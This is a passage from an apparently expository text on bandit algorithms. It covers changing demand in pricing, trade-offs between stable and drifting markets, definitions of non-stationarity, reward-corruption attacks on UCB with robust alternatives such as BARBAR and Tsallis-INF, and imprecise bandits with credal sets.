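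Jiang and Zhao simulated a market with a low-demand phase, in which the best price was 1, and a high-demand phase, in which it was about 2.67. They ran each algorithm 200 times for each horizon, up to 400,000 customers. The table shows MCP-DP's average number of restarts with ten customer features and a linear demand model.

| Demand | 10,000 customers | 100,000 customers | 400,000 customers |
|---|---|---|---|
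| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Three abrupt switches | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 |
| Five smooth cycles | 9.74 | 20.55 | 30.73 |

When demand switched abruptly, MCP-DP performed about as well as a change-detection method designed for such switches, and when demand drifted, it performed about as well as a moving-window method designed for drift. When demand was constant, the moving-window method did much worse than the other two because it kept discarding useful data.

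In another test, demand was low whenever the older change-detection method ran its scheduled price experiments and high the rest of the time. That method never detected a change and failed completely. MCP-DP did much better because it runs most of its price experiments at random times.

### The price of being ready for change

Garivier and Moulines prove that an algorithm with very low regret in a stable market must do badly in some changing one. Suppose the algorithm offers the worse price to only N of T customers when demand is stable. If we divide the customers into slightly more than N equal periods, the worse price gets less than one try per period on average. If that price becomes the better one during just one of these periods, the algorithm will probably miss the change and lose revenue throughout that period of about T/N customers.

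For UCB1, N is of order log T, so its dynamic regret after such a change can be of order T/log T. More generally, an algorithm's regret in the stable market times its regret in the worst changing market is at least of order T, so at least one of the two is at least of order √T. Dynamic regret is never negative, so runs in which the player notices the change can't offset the bad runs, although they can with pseudo-regret.

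Zhang (2026), in *Variance-Aware Non-Stationary Bandits*, finds the trade-off up to constant factors in a simple case without noise. Suppose one price always earns 0.5, and another earns 0.25 but may at some point rise to 0.75. A single try after the rise reveals it, so the seller only has to decide how often to check. The table shows the results for a million customers if the seller checks at random.

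| Share of customers offered the second price | Regret if nothing changes | Average loss before the seller notices a rise |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 25,000 | 10 | 6,250 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 100 | 625 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 250 | 250 |

Zhang proves that no policy can have both regret of about √T after a change and regret of only a power of log T if nothing changes. Methods that don't need S or V can't avoid this trade-off, so for a few prices with clear gaps between them, they have more regret in a stable market than UCB1 would. But the extra regret can be small. Checking one customer in 1,000 loses 250 of the 500,000 that the first price would earn, which seems worthwhile for a seller who isn't sure that demand is stable.

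Less noise reduces the regret caused by drift but can't eliminate it, because even a player who observes rewards exactly has to keep checking arms that may have improved. Zhang gives a rate for this regret, exact up to one logarithmic factor, when the player knows limits on both the variation (V) and the total variance of the rewards. For two arms, a million rounds and V = 1, the regret is about 10,000 with the most noise possible and 1,400 with none, ignoring constants.

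### What counts as non-stationary

A bandit is usually called non-stationary if its reward distributions change over time. Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2023), in *A Definition of Non-Stationary Bandits*, show that the same problem can count as both stationary and non-stationary under this definition. In their example, the first arm succeeds 80% of the time. The second arm's success rate is redrawn independently before each round and is equally likely to be 0 or 1.

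If we treat each drawn rate as that round's reward distribution, the distribution changes in about half of all rounds, so the variation is about T/2. If we instead treat the draw as part of the noise, the second arm is a fair coin and nothing changes, so the variation is zero. The player sees the same rewards under both descriptions.

The choice of description also changes the regret. Under the first description, the benchmark is chosen with knowledge of every draw and earns an average of 0.9 per round, while no player can average more than 0.8. Even an optimal player therefore has a dynamic regret of 1,000 over 10,000 rounds. Under the second description, the same player has a dynamic regret of zero.

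Liu and colleagues propose a definition based only on rewards the player could observe. A bandit is stationary if, for any list of arms, the joint distribution of the rewards from playing them in that order doesn't depend on which rounds the player uses. By this definition, their example is stationary, and so is an ordinary Bayesian bandit, in which the success rates are unknown but fixed. Their example would be non-stationary if the second arm's rate had only a 1% chance of being redrawn each round, because two consecutive rewards from that arm would usually be equal and two distant ones would often differ.

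*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (2022) notes that this definition is stricter than that of a stationary process in probability theory, which only requires that the probabilities stay the same when all the rounds are shifted by the same amount. The bandit with a 1% chance of a redraw meets that weaker requirement. Liu and colleagues also prove that their definition puts two bandits in the same class if no player could tell them apart.

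Their argument also matters for algorithms. Some versions of Thompson sampling for changing rewards draw at random from beliefs about each arm's current success rate. If the second arm's rate has a 99% chance of being redrawn each round, they play that arm almost half of the time because its current rate could be 1. This loses about 0.15 per round compared with always playing the first arm, because what the player learns about the second arm's rate is almost always out of date by the next round.

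The new definition removes the ambiguity, but it doesn't measure how much a change matters. A bandit with a 99% chance of a redraw counts as non-stationary, although the best strategy is to treat the second arm as a fair coin. To choose a window or a restart interval, a seller needs to know how long past sales help predict future ones.

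## Rewards that an outsider can alter within limits

Some changes in the data are deliberate. In pay-per-click advertising, bots can repeatedly run a search that brings up a competitor's ad and never click on it, which makes the ad look unpopular. *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) gives this example, along with fake restaurant reviews. Most of the data are still genuine, so guarding against an all-powerful adversary would be too pessimistic. We can instead assume a limit on the total amount an outsider changes over the whole run, or on what an outsider can do in each round.

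### How little tampering misleads UCB

Suppose the owner of the three page designs uses UCB1 for a million visitors, but every sign-up from designs A and B goes missing from the records. Both designs then appear to get no sign-ups, so UCB1 mostly shows design C, the worst of the three. It returns to A or B only when that design's margin has grown wide enough to make up for a sample mean of zero. If we ignore noise, UCB1 shows A and B about 300 times each in the whole run. About 270 missing records therefore lead to about 200,000 fewer sign-ups. With 10,000 visitors, about 140 records would go missing.

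UCB1 is efficient because it rarely plays arms that look bad, but this also makes it vulnerable, since an outsider can keep a good arm looking bad by falsifying only a few rewards. To make arm C look better than it is, the outsider would have to change rewards in nearly every round.

*Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits* (Jun, Ma and colleagues, 2018) proves that an outsider can control UCB without knowing the arms' mean rewards. Changes to the rewards that add up to order log T can make UCB pick an arm of the outsider's choice in all but a vanishing share of rounds. The same is true of ε-greedy if its exploration rate shrinks as 1/t. Against UCB, an outsider who knows the horizon T needs changes that total only order √(log T).

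*Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on UCB Bandits* (Zuo, 2020) gives an attack that works without knowing the horizon and changes the rewards by a total of order √(log T). It also proves that no attack can succeed with a smaller total, apart from factors of log log T. The total is small because UCB returns to each dismissed arm only about log log T times. The attack requires rewards with no lower limit, such as normally distributed ones. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no altered reward can be below 0, and UCB1 returns to a dismissed arm often enough that the changes must total order log T.

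Zuo also shows that misleading ε-greedy takes changes of order log T, because its random exploration tries every arm about that often, whatever the earlier results. Zuo therefore suspects that UCB is the easiest of the popular algorithms to exploit. But randomising alone doesn't prevent manipulation. Jun and colleagues point out that an outsider who knew the mean rewards could steer any algorithm with logarithmic regret. If the outsider makes a target arm look best, the algorithm's low regret ensures that it rarely picks another.

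### A budget for the whole run

Lykouris and colleagues propose a model in which each round runs as follows:

1. The player sets a probability for each arm.
2. Each arm generates a reward from its own fixed distribution.
3. The outsider sees all these rewards and may change them, as long as they stay between 0 and 1.
4. The player draws an arm and gets its altered reward.

The outsider knows the player's probabilities and past choices, but not which arm the player is about to draw. If xₜ(a) is the original reward and x′ₜ(a) the altered one, the total corruption is

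C = Σₜ maxₐ |x′ₜ(a) − xₜ(a)|.

This total includes changes to arms that the player doesn't pick, whereas Jun and colleagues count only changes to the arm the player picked. For UCB the two totals can be the same, because the outsider can predict its choices. But if the player randomises, an outsider who wants to hide every sign-up from A and B has to prepare a change whenever either design would have succeeded, which happens in 70% of rounds. C is then about 700,000 for a million visitors, even if the player sees only a few hundred of the changes.

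Guarantees stated in terms of C are useful against bots, because each bot visit adds at most 1 to C. They offer little protection against someone who can edit the records after learning which design each visitor saw.

Lykouris and colleagues start from active arm elimination, which plays the arms in turn and permanently drops any arm that is clearly worse than another. A few false results early on can make it drop the best arm. If the player knows the total corruption C, requiring a wider gap between arms before dropping one prevents this. If not, the player can run several copies of the algorithm and pick one at random in each round, with the more cautious copies picked less often. A copy that runs in one round out of 1,000 encounters only about a thousandth of the corruption, so even a C of 1,000 hardly affects it. When a cautious copy drops an arm, the less cautious copies drop it too.

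The pseudo-regret of this method is at most of order

Σ (K·C + log T)/Δ(a) · log(KT),

where the sum is over the worse arms. C is multiplied by K/Δ and a logarithm, which makes the bound weak. For the three designs and a million visitors, it exceeds the regret of random play once C reaches about 140, ignoring constants.

In *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, Gupta, Koren and Talwar reduce the effect of C to a separate term. With probability 1 − δ, the regret of their algorithm, BARBAR, is at most of order

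K·C + Σ (log T)/Δ(a) · log((K/δ) · log T).

BARBAR divides the run into increasingly long periods and sets each arm's share of the plays in each period from its estimated gap in the previous one. Even an arm that looks bad gets some plays in every period, so it can recover from false results. The estimates use only the latest period, so old corruption loses its influence.

BARBAR's constants are again large. At 95% confidence, with a million visitors, it would pick one of the three designs uniformly at random for each of the first 590,000 or so.

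The paper leaves open whether the factor K in K·C is necessary in general. *A Near-optimal, Scalable and Parallelizable Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (2025) addresses this question with a variant called BARBAT. An outsider can manipulate the length of BARBAR's periods because it depends on the observed rewards, whereas BARBAT sets the lengths independently of the rewards.

*Cascading Bandits Robust to Adversarial Corruptions* (2025) lists versions of the corruption model for linear, dueling and multi-agent bandits. In *Action-Manipulation Attacks Against Stochastic Bandits*, Liu and Lai (2020) study an outsider who switches the chosen arm instead of changing the reward.

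### Regret on true or altered rewards

These papers don't all measure regret the same way. Lykouris and colleagues calculate it from the altered rewards, while BARBAR's bound is for regret under the true means. The appropriate measure depends on what the corruption does. If building work next door spoils a restaurant's evenings, diners have a worse time, so the altered rewards matter. If a competitor writes fake reviews, the food is as good as before, so only the true rewards matter.

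The two measures of pseudo-regret differ by at most 2C, because the changes can affect both the best arm's total and the player's total by at most C. This hardly matters for a bound that is already proportional to C. It matters a great deal for Tsallis-INF, whose pseudo-regret on the altered rewards grows only with √C. Zimmert and Seldin prove a bound of order

Σ (log T)/Δ(a) + √(C · Σ (log T)/Δ(a)).

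The square root comes from a small change to the self-bounding argument, which uses the fact that regret equals twice itself minus itself. Corruption can make the subtracted part too large by up to 2C. If we subtract only a fraction λ of the regret, the corruption adds 2λC, but the logarithmic term grows in proportion to 1/λ. Choosing λ to balance these two terms gives the square root.

The table shows the guarantees for the three designs with a million visitors. Random play would lose 100,000 sign-ups. The last column adds 2C to convert the guarantee to true rewards.

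| Total corruption C | Bound on altered rewards | Bound on true rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,457 | 1,457 |
| 270 | 1,948 | 2,488 |
| 1,000 | 2,644 | 4,644 |
| 10,000 | 3,895 | 23,895 |

Altering rewards by a total of 270 was enough to make UCB1 lose 200,000 sign-ups. In the last row, the bound on altered rewards is Tsallis-INF's guarantee against an unlimited adversary, which doesn't depend on C.

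*Improved Analysis of the Tsallis-INF Algorithm in Stochastically Constrained Adversarial Bandits* (Masoudian and Seldin, 2021) tightens the bound without changing the algorithm. It replaces log T under the square root with a logarithm that shrinks as C grows, so the bound merges smoothly into the √(KT) bound for adversarial rewards. For C = 1,000, this lowers the figure of 2,644 only to about 2,550.

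In general, no algorithm can make regret on the true rewards grow more slowly than C. Suppose the sign-up rates of two designs differ by 0.1 and the outsider has a budget of 1,000. By hiding some of the better design's sign-ups, the outsider can make the two look equally good for the first 10,000 visitors. Either design could be the better one, and the player can't tell which, so any algorithm loses about 500 sign-ups or more in at least one of the two cases. Regret on the altered rewards is zero during this time because both designs appear to have the same sign-up rate.

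Even when regret is measured on the altered rewards, the √C bound holds only for pseudo-regret. Lykouris and colleagues prove that, for any algorithm with logarithmic pseudo-regret on uncorrupted problems and any ε > 0, corruption of order T^ε can cause regret of order T^ε with a probability that doesn't shrink as T grows. Their proof adapts Auer and Chiang's argument about rare runs in which the player misses a change.

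### A limit in every round

A budget poorly describes an outsider who can interfere slightly in every round. If the outsider can shift a success rate by 0.1 each round, the budget C grows as 0.1T, and a bound proportional to C is useless. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2024) instead gives each arm a fixed set of reward distributions that the player doesn't know. Whenever the player picks an arm, an opponent chooses any distribution from that arm's set, and may base the choice on everything that has happened so far.

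Each set is a credal set, a closed, convex set of probability distributions. Convexity means that any mixture of two distributions in the set is also in it. Credal sets come from the theory of imprecise probability, which describes uncertainty that a single distribution can't express. Suppose an urn contains 100 red and black balls, with between 40 and 60 of each colour. Someone who wants a guarantee would value a bet that pays $100 on red at $40, and the same bet on black at $40 too. With a single probability for red, the two values would have to total $100. People tend to value such bets less than bets on an urn with exactly 50 balls of each colour, which is called the Ellsberg paradox.

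The lowest mean reward that a credal set allows is its lower prevision. If S(a) is the credal set of arm a, its lower prevision is

v(a) = min E[reward of a], over all distributions in S(a).

The value of the game, V, is the highest lower prevision of any arm. It is the most that a player who knew all the sets could guarantee per round. Regret compares the player with this guarantee:

regret = T·V − E[ Σₜ xₜ(aₜ) ],

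where the opponent makes the player's total reward as low as the sets allow.

Suppose the opponent can set arm A's success rate anywhere between 0.5 and 0.7, while arm B's is fixed at 0.55. The lower previsions (worst-case expected rewards) are 0.5 for A and 0.55 for B, so the value of the game, V, is 0.55 and a cautious player should pick B. The table compares two measures of regret per round, one relative to V and the other relative to the best fixed arm in hindsight.

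| The player always picks | A's success rate | Reward | Regret against V | Regret against the best arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| A | 0.7 | 0.70 | −0.15 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0.7 | 0.55 | 0 | 0.15 |

The value of the game is the easier benchmark to meet. In the last row, a player who always picks B has no regret against that benchmark, but would have earned 1,500 more over 10,000 rounds by picking A.

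If every credal set contains just one distribution, the opponent has no choice to make. Each arm's lower prevision is its mean, V is the best mean, and regret is the ordinary pseudo-regret of a stochastic bandit. If every set instead contains all distributions on [0, 1], the opponent can make every reward zero. V is then zero and no player can have positive regret, so V is meaningless as a benchmark. The best arm in hindsight is still a useful one.

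Appel and Kosoy (2025), in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, explain why the easier benchmark is less lenient than it seems. Several hypotheses about the credal sets can be true at once, and an algorithm with low regret on all of them must do almost as well as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees. If A's success rate is 0.7 in every round and the player's list of hypotheses includes this one, the player must earn close to 0.7 per round. The benchmark also avoids some impossibility results. In certain problems where each round is a sequence of decisions, regret against the best action in hindsight must grow exponentially with the length of the sequence.

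### When the limits are worth learning

When there are only a few arms, Exp3 can handle rewards that an outsider alters within limits. Similarly, it earns nearly the value of a zero-sum game without knowing the rules. Credal sets are more useful when there are too many arms to try separately.

Kosoy's example is a city that sets the timing of its traffic lights every day. The residents of one district make a fixed average number of leisure trips, but how they split them between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and the lights themselves. No fixed distribution describes the traffic. Adversarial linear bandits don't fit either, because they need rewards that vary regularly with the timing, and a small change in timing could cause a sudden change in behaviour. Kosoy requires only that the limits on the opponent vary regularly with the timing. Here, the limit is that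 the average numbers of beach and cinema trips add up to an unknown constant.

Kosoy's algorithm, IUCB (imprecise UCB), uses observed outcomes such as the number of trips on each road, as well as the reward:

1. It keeps a set of hypotheses that are consistent with the data and selects the one that promises the highest guaranteed reward.
2. It plays the best arm under that hypothesis until the average outcome is informative enough to rule out a substantial part of the set.
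3. It removes the hypotheses that no longer fit and starts again.

This works for much the same reason as ordinary UCB. If the outcomes fit the selected hypothesis, the player earns at least the value that hypothesis predicts, which is at least the true value of the game. If they don't fit, the player can narrow the set of hypotheses.

The upper bound on IUCB's regret is of order

(R/S) · D² · W^(5/6) · √T,

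up to logarithmic factors and a smaller term. Here D is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, and W is the number of linear conditions that each hypothesis places on the average outcome. R works like a condition number, and S measures the angle at which the opponent's limits meet the edge of the range of possible outcomes.

Regret is logarithmic in T if, under every hypothesis, the best arm's guaranteed mean exceeds the highest mean that any worse arm allows by at least some fixed amount. The example with two arms lacks this gap because A's success rate can reach 0.7.

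Stochastic linear bandits are a special case of Kosoy's model, so their lower bound of order D√T applies to it too. Kosoy also proves that regret must depend on R and S. The upper bound requires the limits to be equations, such as "beach trips plus cinema trips average 1,000 a day". Inequalities can be much harder. In one family of problems whose limits approach inequalities, with arms on a sphere in d dimensions, regret is at least of order T^((d−3)/(d−1)). For 11 dimensions that is T^0.8, which is about 63,000 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T.

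Appel and Kosoy reduce the factor D² to D and extend the theory to a much wider range of decision problems. They also determine, under some conditions on how well the player can estimate outcomes, which sets of hypotheses allow regret to grow as T raised to a power below 1. Their method has to handle a difficulty that doesn't arise in ordinary stochastic bandits, which is that a prediction can be consistent with the true hypothesis and still be too optimistic. This happens, for example, if the true hypothesis is only that an arm pays at least 0.7, the arm always pays 0.8, and the player keeps predicting 0.9.

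The solution is a simulated prediction market in which each hypothesis is treated as a bettor against the player's current forecast. An extra bettor makes money whenever the forecast overestimates rewards. The player sets the forecast so that the bettors' total wealth never changes. No bettor can therefore keep winning indefinitely, so the forecast cannot persistently overestimate rewards.

Neither IUCB nor Appel and Kosoy's method is guaranteed to run in reasonable time. *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits* (Kosoy and Pathak, 2026) gives the first efficient algorithm, which applies when the arms and outcomes form balls, rewards are linear and the limits are linear equations. Its regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors, the best possible rate.

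In an early version, the player divided the T rounds into blocks of n and played one arm throughout each block, choosing it according to a region of outcomes that the player considered possible. If a block's average outcome fell within the region, the block added at most about √n to the regret. Otherwise it could add up to n, but the player then enlarged the region, which could happen only about log n times. The total regret was about n log n + T/√n, or T^(2/3) for the best n. The AI model GPT-6 Astra found the improvement used in the final version, which ends a block as soon as its average is clearly outside the region and so lowers the rate to √T.

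If the outcomes form a simplex instead of a ball, as the probabilities of several distinct events do, finding the best arm becomes NP-hard, even for a player who already knows the credal sets. Kosoy and Pathak also construct a problem in which finding the best arm is easy once the player knows the sets, but learning to play well is still computationally hard.
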